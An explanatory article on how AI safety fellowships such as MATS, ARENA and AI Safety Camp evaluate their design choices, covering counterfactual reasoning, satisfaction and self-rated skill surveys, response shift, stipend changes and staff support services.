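# How AI safety fellowships evaluate their own design choices

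## What is a program retrospective, and what question is it meant to answer?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people enter it through short training programs run by small teams and funded largely by donors. After a run, the organizers often publish a retrospective, a report on how the cohort (that run's participants) fared, what it achieved and what the organizers will change next time. Retrospectives are also the main public evidence on design choices, meaning the features organizers can set, such as the stipend, the program's length, the support staff and how they select applicants.

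MATS, which began in late 2021 as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for a full-time research project. It aims to increase the number of people working to reduce risks from powerful AI, and it looks for people the usual routes miss, including technical researchers new to machine learning and policy professionals. The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. For the ten-week autumn 2026 cohort, based in Berkeley and London, MATS offered $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. More than 80% of fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS numbered its winter 2023-24 cohort 5.0 and its summer 2026 cohort 10.0, and it uses ".1" for the extension phase.

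ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week course (the first week is optional) held in a shared London office, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). Participants work through exercises on reinforcement learning, model testing and the inner workings of language models, then finish with a project. ARENA chooses people for their technical skill, especially in Python, and for how likely they are to work on safety rather than general AI development. Twenty-six people completed ARENA 8.0, which ran from May 25 to June 26, 2026, and twelve of them held or were pursuing a doctorate.

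AI Safety Camp is part-time, online and more open. For three months (January to April in 2026), teams of volunteers work on projects that their leaders proposed. The leaders pick their own teams, and the camp requires them to give at least ten hours a week. Projects listed for the eleventh edition range from detecting when a language model is planning far ahead to organizing nonviolent protest for a ban on superintelligence (AI Safety Camp, 2025). The camp aims for future AI to be reasonably safe or not built at all, and it gives newcomers a way to find out whether they can help.

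### Who writes retrospectives, and who reads them

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) is one of the fuller examples. It begins with what changed since the previous cohort, including a cut in the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour. It then sets out a theory of change, an argument for how the program's activities lead to its goal, and explains how MATS chose its mentors and then 63 scholars (its term for fellows at the time) from 429 applicants. It also reports survey answers from scholars and mentors, and mentors' ratings of the scholars. The planned changes include an advisory board for choosing mentors and wider testing of applicants' programming. ARENA's reports are narrower. They rest mostly on two surveys, one before the first day and one on the last, and their lists of improvements include details as small as air conditioning in the summer accommodation.

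Program staff write most of these documents. At ARENA, the operations lead produced the 8.0 report and the program lead reviewed it. Small errors still get through this kind of review. In the summary, ARENA reports 30 offers, but further down it reports that 35 people were selected, of whom 8 could not come. The larger figure is probably right, since subtracting those 8 leaves the 27 who started. In its 7.0 report, ARENA gives the average enjoyment rating for the 6.0 cohort as 8.7 out of 10, but it had originally published 8.9.

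Organizers use the results to plan the next cohort. An analysis of MATS selection data, generated in May 2026 with no named author, was explicitly meant to inform how MATS would choose its autumn fellows. Applicants see similar figures in advertisements. MATS (2026) told people considering the summer cohort that fellows in its latest program had rated the experience 9.4 out of 10 on average. Organizers hope that funders read the results too. ARENA thanks its funder, Coefficient Giving, at the end of its reports, and it called ARENA 7.0 arguably the best cohort of its "2025 grant period". In its 2026 fundraiser, AI Safety Camp presented its record of launching careers directly after an offer of matched donations.

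In early 2024, AI Safety Camp's organizers were close to giving up for lack of money. They told potential donors that, by a preliminary estimate, the camp produced one new safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. The estimate came from Arb Research, a consultancy the organizers had hired to assess the camp. A commenter objected that the assessment was not independent because the camp had commissioned it.

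None of this implies dishonesty. ARENA prints complaints about rushed lectures, a crowded office and a 40-minute commute, and MATS publishes criticism from its own mentors. The pressure shows up more in which comparisons the reports make. When enjoyment rose to 9.7 in ARENA 7.0, the report compared that figure with the lower scores of the previous two cohorts. The 8.0 report gives its enjoyment score of 8.8 without mentioning the 9.7, so readers have to check the earlier report to see the drop. It does point out that participants' confidence in their choice of field rose by more than it had in 7.0.

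### Satisfaction, careers and features

A retrospective can address whether participants were satisfied, whether the program changed their careers, and whether one of the program's features worked better than an alternative would have. These questions need different evidence, but reports often don't separate them.

Participants can report how satisfied they were, but a program's effect on their careers is harder to measure. At the end of ARENA 8.0, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety due to start within four months. ARENA counts these jobs among outcomes that it calls an exceptional return, but it also discloses that all six participants had their offers before the course began, so the five weeks of teaching cannot have produced them. Six more participants were still in hiring processes, two of which came about through being at ARENA or LISA. ARENA describes these two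 as placements it brought about, although neither person had yet been hired.

The evidence about program features is even weaker. Participants in ARENA 8.0 rated the value of being based at LISA at 9.4 out of 10, and ARENA takes this as evidence that holding the course there is valuable for building relationships in the field. But every participant worked at LISA, so the rating can't show whether another office, or a cheaper one, would have served them as well.

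A program can have a large effect even when one of its features has none. Suppose a three-month fellowship takes 40 people and pays each of them $6,000 a month. A year later, 24 of them work in AI safety. Without the fellowship, 10 of the 40 would have entered the field anyway, so the program added 14 people. Now suppose that the same 40 would have come for $4,000 a month, worked just as hard and ended up in the same jobs. The extra $2,000 a month then added nobody to the field, and the $240,000 it cost could have paid the lower stipend to another 20 fellows.

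The organizers of this fellowship would see only the 24. They might well credit the generous stipend, and their data would not show that they were wrong.

### The counterfactual

What the organizers lack is the counterfactual: what would have happened to the same people without the program, or without the feature. The example contains one of each. Write Y(6,000) for the number of the 40 who work in the field after a fellowship at the higher stipend, Y(4,000) for the number after a fellowship at the lower one, and Y(none) for the number with no fellowship at all. Then:

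- effect of the program = Y(6,000) − Y(none) = 24 − 10 = 14
- effect of the higher stipend = Y(6,000) − Y(4,000) = 24 − 24 = 0

The second line does not include Y(none), so even a perfect estimate of what the program as a whole achieved would not help anyone set the stipend.

Nobody can observe two of these outcomes for one person, because someone who spends the autumn at MATS cannot also spend it elsewhere. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Admitting the same person a year later does not solve it, because by then the person has learned other things and the job market has changed. Running someone through the program twice at different stipends does not solve it either, because they keep what they learned the first time. The usual solution is to compare groups instead of individuals. If two groups are alike on average except for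 the feature, one group's results can stand in for the other's missing results. A survey of a single cohort before and after a course does not provide this comparison, because people also learn when they are not on a course.

Programs without a comparison group often ask participants what they would have done otherwise. MATS had its winter 2023-24 scholars complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…". Rocket and colleagues report that 24% said they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they would have worked at a technology company outside the field. For the independent researchers, MATS could offer acceleration, which means helping people who would have joined the field anyway become productive sooner. For some of the technology workers, the effect may have been conversion, which means bringing in people who would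 otherwise not have joined. Both percentages are based on guesses by people who had just won a place. In Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp, Holton and Yagudin tried to estimate conversion by tracing participants' careers as well as surveying them.

### Four levels of outcome

Even with a perfect comparison group, an evaluator would have to decide which outcomes to compare. A common scheme comes from Donald Kirkpatrick, an American specialist in workplace training, who in 1959 distinguished four levels on which training can succeed: participants like it, they learn from it, they behave differently afterwards, and their new behavior produces results for whoever wanted the training.

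| Level | What it covers | Measures that safety programs use | When they arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Whether participants liked the program | Enjoyment ratings, willingness to recommend it, ratings of teaching and venue | By the last day |
| Learning | What participants can now do | Self-rated skill before and after, graded research plans, mentors' ratings | By the end of the program |
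| Behavior | What they go on to do | Job applications, jobs in AI safety, continued research | Months to years later |
| Results | What their work achieves | Publications, citations, new organizations, as stand-ins for reduced risk | Years later |

Organizers rely on the top two rows partly because participants are all in one place on the last day and will fill in a form, while former participants scatter. Organizers also have little time. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, and it closed applications for autumn 2026 on June 7, when the summer cohort had barely begun. The analysis meant to guide autumn selection could use the summer cohort's applications but nothing its fellows had done. Evidence for the later rows has to come from older programs. Holton and Yagudin traced participants from the fourth to sixth editions of AI Safety Camp, partly because enough time had passed for later research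 to appear. By then the camp had changed, growing from 32 participants in its fourth edition to 130 in its ninth.

Good results on the early measures don't guarantee progress toward the goal, because any later step in the table can fail. People can enjoy a course but learn little, or learn a lot but use it outside AI safety. ARENA acknowledges that the skills it teaches apply equally to general AI development. A graduate may take a safety job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have filled. Programs also disagree about what counts as success at the last step. MATS names OpenAI among the organizations its mentors come from. In its funding case for the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp lists a job at OpenAI among its alumni's positions but says it considers such positions net negative. Holton and Yagudin had to assume that more safety research is good before they could estimate the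 value of producing researchers.

### Stating the goals first: ARENA's four criteria

A program can guard against picking its best-looking figure afterwards by setting its goals in advance. ARENA has judged its last three cohorts, 6.0 to 8.0, against the same four goals: finding high-quality participants, improving their machine learning skills for safety work, integrating them into the AI safety community, and speeding up their move into the field.

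ARENA's criteria cover higher levels of Kirkpatrick's model than its measures do. Sourcing describes who arrived, so it is not an outcome of the course. ARENA supports it with the number of applications (571 for 8.0, up from about 370 for 7.0) and with participants' backgrounds. Upskilling belongs to learning, and the evidence for it is participants' ratings of their own skill. Integration sounds like behavior, but its main measure is the rating of the LISA office, which is a reaction. Acceleration is also behavior, and here ARENA does count jobs and applications, as well as asking participants how confident they feel.

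ARENA also chose its criteria without deciding what result would count as falling short, and it has judged all three cohorts successful. Without such a threshold, it can interpret similar data in different ways. Participants in 7.0 rated their own skills in reinforcement learning and evaluations higher at the start than earlier cohorts had, which ARENA took to fit its impression of an especially strong group. When participants in 8.0 rated theirs lower, ARENA did not conclude that the group was weaker. It suggested that the many doctoral researchers from outside the field were more aware of their gaps, which may well be correct. No answer to the question about confidence in AI safety as a career could count against the course, because ARENA would regard a participant's loss of confidence as just as useful as a gain. The average rose from 7.4 to 8.7 during 8.0, which ARENA counts in the program's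 favor.

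## What do participants' satisfaction and skill ratings measure?

Organizers usually get their first evidence about a cohort from a form that participants fill in on the last day. On ARENA's form, participants answer most questions with a rating out of 10. For open-ended questions, staff identify recurring themes and count how many participants raised each one.

### The Net Promoter Score

MATS asked scholars in its winter 2023-24 cohort how likely they were to recommend the program to a friend or colleague. The average answer was 9.2 out of 10. MATS also converted the answers into a Net Promoter Score, a measure that companies use to track customer loyalty. The score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 (promoters) minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6 (detractors). People who answer 7 or 8 count only toward the total.

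Net Promoter Score = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors

Suppose 20 fellows answer: 13 give a 9 or 10, five give a 7 or 8, and two give a 6 or less. Subtracting the 10% who gave a 6 or less from the 65% who gave a 9 or 10 produces a score of +55, on a scale from −100 to +100. If two of the fellows who answered 8 had answered 9 instead, the average would have risen by only 0.1, but the score would have risen to +65. Similarly, in MATS's data, scholars' average likelihood of recommending its research managers was 7.9 and mentors' was 7.7, yet the scores were +23 and +7.

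Scholars' ratings of the whole program gave a net promoter score of +74, which MATS took as evidence that the program was very successful. MATS gives two figures, 56 and 61, for how many of the 63 scholars answered its final questions. Only 61 fits the score, because no set of 56 answers can produce +74. With 61 answers, 45 more promoters than detractors would give 73.8, which rounds to 74.

A score this high means that most scholars were glad they came. MATS can't learn from it which features they valued, because each scholar gave one rating for the mentor, housing, stipend and other scholars combined.

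### Little room at the top

ARENA asks participants how much they enjoyed the program overall. The average was 9.1 among the 33 participants in ARENA 4.0 (autumn 2024), 9.3 among 28 in ARENA 5.0 (spring 2025) and 8.9 among 27 in ARENA 6.0 (autumn 2025). It then rose to 9.7 among 29 in ARENA 7.0 (January and February 2026) and fell to 8.8 among 26 in ARENA 8.0 (May and June 2026).

Averages this high make it hard to tell a good design from a better one, a problem statisticians call a ceiling effect. In ARENA 7.0, 21 of the 29 participants gave a 10, so the other eight must have averaged about 9. If ARENA had then improved the course so much that everyone would have rated it a full point higher, those 21 could still only have given a 10, and the average would have risen by less than 0.3.

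Small cohorts make the problem worse. If individual answers vary by about a point around the average, two cohorts of 28 can easily differ by half a point by chance. The average ratings of ARENA 4.0, 5.0 and 6.0 differ by no more than that. To reliably detect a real improvement of 0.3 points, ARENA would need about 175 people under each design, but its last five cohorts had 143 participants in total.

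Enjoyment ratings near the top of the scale can still fall noticeably. ARENA's rating dropped from 9.7 in 7.0 to 8.8 in the new cohort, which is more than chance would normally produce, and the number of perfect tens fell from 21 of 29 to 10 of 26. But ARENA had also changed the curriculum and the accommodation, and the new cohort had more doctoral researchers and fewer software engineers, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these changes. Ratings this high can signal a problem, but they aren't useful for choosing between two good programmes.

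### How programs measure learning

ARENA asks participants to rate their skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) before the course and again at the end. The main subjects are interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) and evaluations (testing what a language model can do or tends to do). The table gives the average ratings before and after each cohort in 2025 and 2026.

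| Cohort | Respondents | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, spring 2025 | 28 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.9 → 7.5 |
| 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.2 → 7.0 |
| 7.0, early 2026 | 29 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 |
| 8.0, summer 2026 | 26 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.7 → 7.3 |

ARENA also gives lower starting figures for 6.0 elsewhere in its report, 3.4 for interpretability and 3.9 for evaluations. These match the starting figures for 5.0, so they may be left over from the earlier report.

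Every average in the table rose by between 2.4 and 3.6 points. Participants spent weeks on these subjects and very likely learned something, and their ratings are reasonable evidence that they felt more capable. The ratings are weaker evidence of how much the teaching contributed, since easy material can also make ratings rise quickly. In 5.0, ARENA called the gain in evaluations the most dramatic in the curriculum, but the same participants estimated that they could have learned that week's material on their own in 1.3 weeks, less than for any other week.

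ARENA also asks about particular tasks, and ratings for these tend to rise more. In 8.0, participants' confidence in building a DQN agent, a standard kind of program that learns from rewards, went from 3.3 to 7.9, while their rating for reinforcement learning as a whole went from 3.0 to 6.0. One reason is surely that the course taught them to build a DQN agent. Another may be that people's standard for an "expert in reinforcement learning" can rise as they see how much there is to know, while the meaning of "build a DQN agent" hardly changes. But ratings for specific tasks also reach the top of the scale sooner. After 8.0, 16 of the 26 participants rated their confidence in building a simple transformer (the type of network behind language models) at 10, so the question could hardly show whether a different way of teaching it would have worked better.

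MATS tried to give its rating scales a fixed meaning by describing what certain scores meant. For depth, it asked "How strong are your technical skills as relevant to your chosen research direction?" and defined 1 as a complete novice, 5 as average for a researcher in the area and 10 as world class. For research taste, an 8 meant the scholar could usually find and pursue fruitful directions independently. Between the start and end of the winter 2023-24 program, the average rating rose by 1.53 points for depth, 1.93 for breadth of knowledge about the field, 1.35 for taste and 1.25 for theory of change.

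Some scholars rated themselves lower at the end than they had earlier. MATS suggested that they may have realized they had understood less than they thought, or that their judgment may vary from day to day, since they could not see their earlier answers.

### When training changes the standard

Psychologists call that second possibility response shift, in which the training changes the standard by which people judge themselves, so their ratings before and after are no longer on the same scale. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Using the Retrospective Post then Pre Test Design* (2005), a guide for evaluators, gives the example of a man who rates how often he shares his interests. During a course he learns that this involves more than he had thought, and at the end he answers "Seldom". He seems to have got worse, although his behavior may not have changed.

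In the 1970s, the psychologist George Howard and colleagues evaluated an Air Force workshop meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after it than before. When the researchers interviewed them, they found that the workshop had changed participants' view of how dogmatic they had been to begin with.

Howard's remedy was to ask participants at the end of a course to rate both their current skill and, looking back, their skill at the start. Suppose a participant rates her skill at 4 before a course and 6 after it, but at the end rates her starting skill at 3. The usual before-and-after comparison gives a gain of 2 points, and the look-back method gives 3. The 1-point difference between her two ratings of her starting skill is the measured response shift.

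The choice of method can change the result. Rohs (1999), in *Response Shift Bias*, found that students' ratings on a leadership course differed significantly between the two methods. But this difference doesn't show which method is right. To find out, researchers need a measure of learning that doesn't depend on students' self-assessments, and preferably a comparison group of students who had no training.

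*An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* (Nakonezny and Rodgers, 2005) used both self-ratings and a test to study 240 undergraduates in Texas. Of these, 124 attended lectures on the epidemiology of infectious diseases and 116 took a different health course. The students rated their knowledge of infectious disease epidemiology from 0 to 5 and took a ten-question multiple-choice test. The researchers randomly assigned some students to skip the ratings or the test at the beginning, to check whether answering early affected later answers. At the end, everyone rated their current knowledge and then, with that rating in front of them, their knowledge three months earlier.

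Students who had attended the lectures later rated their starting knowledge 0.16 points lower than they had at the time. Response shift would lower the rating, but a change this small could also be chance. Students who had not attended the lectures, and whose test scores had not improved, lowered their starting rating by 0.30 points, even though no lecture could have changed their standards. Nakonezny and Rodgers suspected that these students, who were earning bonus points for taking part, wanted to give the researchers a good result.

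Calculated from the published averages for students who gave ratings at both times, the gain under the usual method is about 1.2 points with the lectures and 0.1 without. Under the look-back method, it is 1.4 and 0.4. An evaluator using only the look-back method, with no comparison group, would therefore have found a gain of 0.4 points among students who had no lectures. After subtracting the comparison group's gain, the two methods nearly agree, at 1.1 and 1.0 points.

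Nakonezny and Rodgers nevertheless favor asking students afterwards to rate where they started, because in the group that had the lectures, gains measured this way matched the change in test scores somewhat better. The correlation was 0.32, against 0.26 for the usual method, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Both numbers are low. A single rating and a ten-question test are imprecise, which lowers any correlation, but students' sense of how much they had learned was still a poor guide to which of them had learned most. The researchers recommend collecting both starting ratings, which seems right and would add only a few questions to ARENA's final form.

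Some programs ask participants afterwards how much they have improved. MATS asked its mentors, who estimated on average that taking part had made them 18% better at mentoring than they would otherwise have been. Asking only once prevents people's standards from shifting between ratings, but the answers depend entirely on their memory of where they started and their idea of what the program should have done for them. Nakonezny and Rodgers found no significant memory distortion over four months, but *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, a study of older hospital patients, found that faulty recall probably affects retrospective ratings in such groups.

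Some participants in ARENA 6.0 thought response shift was hiding some of their progress. They said they had become more aware of the gaps in their skills, and that their first ratings had not reflected this. ARENA attributed the problem to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. In the next two cohorts, it asked participants how accurate their first self-assessment had been. If rising standards were hiding much of the progress, most people should have answered that they had rated themselves too highly. In 7.0, roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated, underestimated and correctly judged their skills. In 8.0, most thought they had been about right, a significant minority thought they had rated themselves too low, and only two said they had overestimated. For those who had underestimated themselves, the before-and-after comparison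 overstates the gain, because they started with more skill than they claimed. Nobody can recalculate the gains from these answers, because ARENA did not ask participants for a corrected rating.

### Which way the other biases push

Courtesy pushes ratings up. ARENA participants spend five weeks eating and working alongside the organizers, who have paid for their food and accommodation. Participants may also hope for introductions or references later, and they have reason to think the staff will know who wrote what. In its report on 6.0, ARENA mentions that its youngest participant, aged 18, and its oldest, aged 53, both rated their enjoyment highly, so someone could match answers to people. Courtesy can inflate learning gains too, by raising the final rating or, as Nakonezny and Rodgers suspected, by lowering the look-back rating.

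People also tend to value something more when they went through effort or discomfort to get it, which psychologists call effort justification. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills put some women through an embarrassing initiation before letting them join a discussion group. These women rated the same dull discussion more highly than women who had got in easily. Someone who has passed ARENA's coding test and interview, taken five weeks away from work and struggled through the exercises has a similar reason to conclude that the program was worthwhile. This would also raise ratings, though no program has measured by how much.

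Non-response usually biases ratings in the same direction, because people who leave early are often less happy than those who stay. This bias is smaller in last-day surveys than in alumni surveys. One of the 27 people who started ARENA 8.0 left partway through, and the enjoyment figure covers the 26 who remained. Even if the missing person had given the lowest possible rating, the average would have fallen only from 8.8 to 8.5. If 61 of MATS's 63 scholars answered the recommendation question, the two missing answers would have left the score between +68 and +75, compared with the reported +74.

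Ratings from optional forms may not represent the whole cohort. When ARENA first taught evaluations, in 4.0, only 12 of the 33 participants filled in that week's feedback form, and they rated their enjoyment at 4.9 out of 7 on average. Depending on how the other 21 would have answered, the true average could have been anywhere from 2.4 to 6.2. It is also unclear whether 4.9 is too high or too low. The most common complaint was bugs in the code, and people annoyed by bugs may have been especially keen to fill in the form, or too busy fixing the code to do so.

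Inflated ratings crowd together at the top of the scale, where differences between designs disappear. Without this crowding, inflation of the same size in every cohort would do little harm to a comparison between two designs, because it would cancel out.

### What surveys do well, and what a test would add

The same surveys are much more trustworthy for finding faults. Participants know best whether their bedroom was too hot to sleep in or the lecturer went too fast, and neither judgment requires a counterfactual. Courtesy and effort justification both discourage complaints, so the complaints participants do make deserve extra weight. In ARENA 8.0, participants gave the teaching an average of 8.7 out of 10, and 12 of the 26 gave it a perfect score. That average alone would have given ARENA little reason to look at the morning lectures, but around ten participants criticized them in their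 written answers, most often for being rushed.

Comparisons within a cohort are also more informative than overall scores, because the same grateful people rate every part of the course. O'Rourke and McDougall, reporting on ARENA's second run in 2023, asked participants how well structured each chapter was. The median rating was 9 out of 10 for transformers and interpretability, but 6 for reinforcement learning and 5 for training models at large scale. Participants who like their hosts will evidently still give low scores when the question is specific enough. It is harder to tell from surveys how to fix a problem. About as many participants in ARENA 8.0 praised the lectures as criticized them, and those who wanted a change suggested longer lectures, reading beforehand or an outline the night before.

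O'Rourke and McDougall also wanted a measure of learning besides self-report, and proposed judging final projects on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and engineering practice. Three years later, ARENA still measures learning through self-ratings in its reports, although its staff already give applicants a coding test.

A skill test at the beginning and end of the course would measure participants against the same standard. ARENA could, for instance, give participants a broken training program to fix on the first day and another of equal difficulty on the last, then have someone grade the work without knowing which day it came from. Participants' gratitude or changed ideas of expertise could not raise these marks. If ARENA reused the tasks in later cohorts and kept them secret, it could also see whether a new way of teaching reinforcement learning improved participants'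 skill or only how they felt about the subject.

The test would have to be hard. In MATS's winter 2023-24 selection, 40% of accepted scholars got full marks on a general programming test, so repeating that test could not have shown progress among them. The test would also have to cover more than the exact exercises in the course, or ARENA would be measuring how well people remember them. ARENA would still need a comparison group to attribute a higher mark on the last day to the teaching.

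MATS has partly addressed the limits of self-ratings by having other people grade scholars' work. In winter 2023-24, ten alumni marked the scholars' research plans against a rubric, with a median of 76 out of 100. People attending the final symposium, including other scholars, marked the talks, which averaged 86. Each scholar did each assignment only once, so the marks don't measure improvement, and fellow scholars may be as generous as survey respondents. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work, was a tougher judge. At the start of the program, 69% of scholars felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. Of the 42 who then applied to the fund to continue their research, 30 received grants. That suggests the confidence had some basis, though some of those scholars might have written a successful application before the program.

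## How have survey answers been used to change a program?

The simplest use of a survey is to find a fault and fix it. For example, after ARENA 4.0 in autumn 2024, several participants complained about maintenance problems in their housing and long journeys to the office, and some said this had affected their learning. ARENA promised to spend more on housing and book it earlier.

For ARENA 5.0, in spring 2025, staff did both and also visited every property in advance. In its next report, ARENA concluded that the effort had "paid dividends" and cited an average daily attendance of 96%. This is weak evidence, since ARENA had published no attendance figure for 4.0, and people who have taken five weeks off for a course will usually attend even if there are problems with their housing.

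By 6.0, ARENA considered its scattered Airbnb properties merely adequate. For 7.0, it put everyone in one building near the office and reported "overwhelmingly positive feedback". In 8.0, participants again shared a building, but this one was hot and 40 minutes from the office, and ARENA described the feedback as mixed. ARENA could not have told from participants' praise in 7.0 how much they valued sharing a building and how much they valued living close to work.

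Participants' complaints about housing came from experience, but MATS has also based a change on scholars' answers about a hypothetical program that would have paid them less.

### The stipend cut

In summer 2023, MATS scholars received $40 an hour, or $6,400 for a month of 40-hour weeks. MATS then asked alumni for the lowest stipend at which they would have taken part. According to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, the average answer was $2,160 a month, and 35% said they would have taken part without a stipend. The others wanted $3,486 on average, which would make the overall average about $2,270 rather than $2,160. For winter 2023-24, MATS and AI Safety Support, the organization that paid the stipends, chose $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month.

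MATS justified this rate by saying that it would have satisfied 85% of alumni, was more than double their average minimum and was still higher than what comparable academic programs paid. The average minimum is not much use for setting a stipend, because someone willing to come for free lowers the average without helping a scholar who needs $5,500 a month to support a family. The 85% figure is more useful because it implies that 15% of alumni, or about nine people in a cohort of 60, would not have come at the new rate.

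When MATS asked some alumni why they would have accepted such low stipends, they mentioned savings, other funding, jobs they could return to, and the free housing, food and office space. Some had expected to earn little while changing fields. One alum would have come without a stipend but thought that paying one showed the program was serious. Asking alumni for the lowest stipend they would accept doesn't measure this effect, because the signal matters most to people who haven't yet decided to apply.

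A later MATS report, on a 2024 survey of alumni from its first four cohorts, gives a conflicting figure of $4,800 a month for the summer 2023 stipend, which would mean that the rate never fell. This is probably a mistake, since the same sentence refers readers to the winter retrospective, where Rocket and colleagues describe the cut and the reasons for it. The winter rate is not in doubt, because MATS's October 2023 call for applications offered $12,000 for two weeks of training and about eight of research, or $30 an hour. Fewer than half of the alumni answered the 2024 survey, and 30% of those who did said they would have taken part without a stipend, close to the earlier 35%.

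MATS estimated that paying scholars $30 an hour instead of $40 allowed it to accept about 18 more of them. That seems slightly high. The money that paid 63 scholars at the lower rate would have paid 47 at the higher one, a difference of 16, and each additional scholar also needs housing and office space. MATS may have included savings on a preliminary training month, for which 24 people received stipends. Either way, the gain was large for a program that could not afford as many scholars as its mentors wanted. MATS also noted that its budget isn't really fixed, because a lower cost per scholar might encourage donations.

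### Would the same caveats apply at any stipend?

MATS acknowledged that alumni answered knowing how much they had gained from the program. People deciding whether to apply do not know this, so the alumni's answers probably understate the stipend applicants need. MATS also acknowledged survivorship bias, since anyone who found the stipend too low would not have joined and so could not be surveyed as an alumnus.

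MATS replied that these caveats would apply however high it set the stipend. That is true, but a bias that is always present can still lead to the wrong stipend. Suppose there are 100 suitable people, and the lowest hourly stipends they would accept are spread evenly between $0 and $50. At $40, 80 of them would come. If the organizers survey those 80 and choose a rate that satisfies 85% of them, they will pay $34, and 68 people will come. Surveying those 68 and applying the same rule gives $29. A third round gives about $25, at which only 49 people would come. In every survey, 85% of respondents would be satisfied with the new rate, because the people who dropped out are not surveyed.

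MATS has not kept cutting its stipend, which is $5,000 a month for autumn 2026. For a single cut, survivorship bias is less of a problem than MATS suggested. Someone who stayed away at $40 an hour would also have stayed away at $30, so leaving that person out doesn't distort the estimate of how many people MATS would lose. The omission would matter if MATS wanted to know whether $50 would attract better researchers. Hindsight is a more serious problem, because some of the 85% might have turned down $30 before they knew what MATS was like.

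Whether the cut was worthwhile also depends on which applicants it deters. MATS has far more applicants than places, so if it lost nine people, the next-best applicants would take their places. MATS considers the people it narrowly rejects generally quite talented, but it also believes that most of its impact comes from its most promising scholars. If the people who need $40 an hour are mostly experienced engineers with high salaries and children, losing a few of them could outweigh the benefit of 16 or 18 extra places.

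### What applicant data would show

MATS concluded from its alumni's survey answers that it could lower the stipend without harming the quality of its applicants. Only data on applicants can show whether it was right. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports 461 applicants for that cohort, and 429 people applied for the winter cohort, a fall of 7%. MATS also heard that the lower stipend had put one person off. But the fall could have other causes: students are freer in summer, most of the mentors had changed, and a competing fellowship was running in Berkeley at the same time.

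Other comparisons between the two cohorts are just as hard to interpret. The share of scholars who might otherwise have worked at a technology company, and who probably gave up the most pay, appears to have fallen from 41% to 21%. But MATS let scholars choose several answers in summer and told them to pick one in winter. Mentors of both cohorts gave an average of 8.1 out of 10 when MATS asked how strongly they supported their scholars continuing. That is mildly reassuring, although most of these mentors were new.

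MATS could learn more by asking all applicants for the lowest stipend they would accept, before they know whether they have a place. It would need to hide the answers from the people choosing scholars, so that nobody could gain by naming a low figure. It could then check whether its strongest applicants need more than the rest. It could also compare the experience and current pay of people who applied before and after a stipend change, and ask people who decline an offer why.

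These methods would still miss people who see the stipend in an advertisement and never apply. MATS could reach some of them by contacting people who abandon an application. To measure the stipend's effect on who applies properly, MATS would have to vary the advertised amount at random.

### From Scholar Support to Research Management

For the same winter cohort, MATS changed the help its staff gave scholars. In summer 2023 it had offered Scholar Support, optional, confidential coaching on productivity, career plans and research strategy. Of the 60 scholars, 49 used it at least once, but ten accounted for half the hours. The ratings did not suggest that it needed replacing. Users' average likelihood of recommending it was 7.9 out of 10, and its Net Promoter Score was +28.

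The case for a change came mainly from the staff's reasoning. In the summer retrospective, Rocket and colleagues suggested that strict confidentiality was wasting useful information, because mentors did not hear how their scholars were doing and coaches did not know what the mentors wanted. During the extension phase in autumn 2023, a MATS coordinator in London tried having each of one mentor's scholars attend a compulsory weekly meeting about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for the mentor. The coordinator summarized the answers in a weekly report. The mentor said that these reports provided almost all the value of one-to-one check-ins. MATS called the approach Research Management and made it the main form of staff support that winter.

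One enthusiastic mentor can show that a service is workable and useful to somebody. But this mentor had helped run the pilot, and weekly summaries are more useful to mentors with several scholars than to those with one.

After the winter program, MATS asked scholars and mentors how much they had valued Research Management, including how large a grant would have been as good as the meetings. The table compares their answers with what scholars had said about Scholar Support.

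| | Scholar Support: scholars, summer 2023 | Research Management: scholars, winter 2023-24 | Research Management: mentors, winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of recommending it | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Net Promoter Score | +28 | +23 | +7 |
| Equivalent grant, median | $750 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Equivalent grant, average | $3,705 | $1,711 | $5,900 |
| Extra work accomplished, median | not reported | 10% | 10% |
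| Productive hours gained, median | 8 | 10 | 4 |

Only about 15 mentors answered, so a score of +7 means promoters outnumbered detractors by one. Although Research Management saved mentors fewer hours than it saved scholars, mentors put a higher price on it, probably because their time is worth more. Among people who reported gaining time, the average value implied by their answers was $690 an hour for mentors and $160 for scholars.

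The median scholar gained one productive hour a week from either service, with 8 hours over eight weeks of Scholar Support and 10 hours over ten weeks of Research Management. The average value scholars placed on the service, expressed as a grant, fell by more than half, but one scholar had valued Scholar Support at $40,000 and confirmed that this was not a typo. If about 30 people answered, as the published total of hours suggests, the summer average for Scholar Support would have been around $2,450 without that scholar.

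The two groups of scholars also differed. In summer, MATS asked these questions only of scholars who had chosen to use Scholar Support and presumably expected it to help. In winter, 92% of the scholars who answered the final survey had met a research manager, including some who might never have asked for one. Similar ratings from this less willing group could mean that Research Management was the better service.

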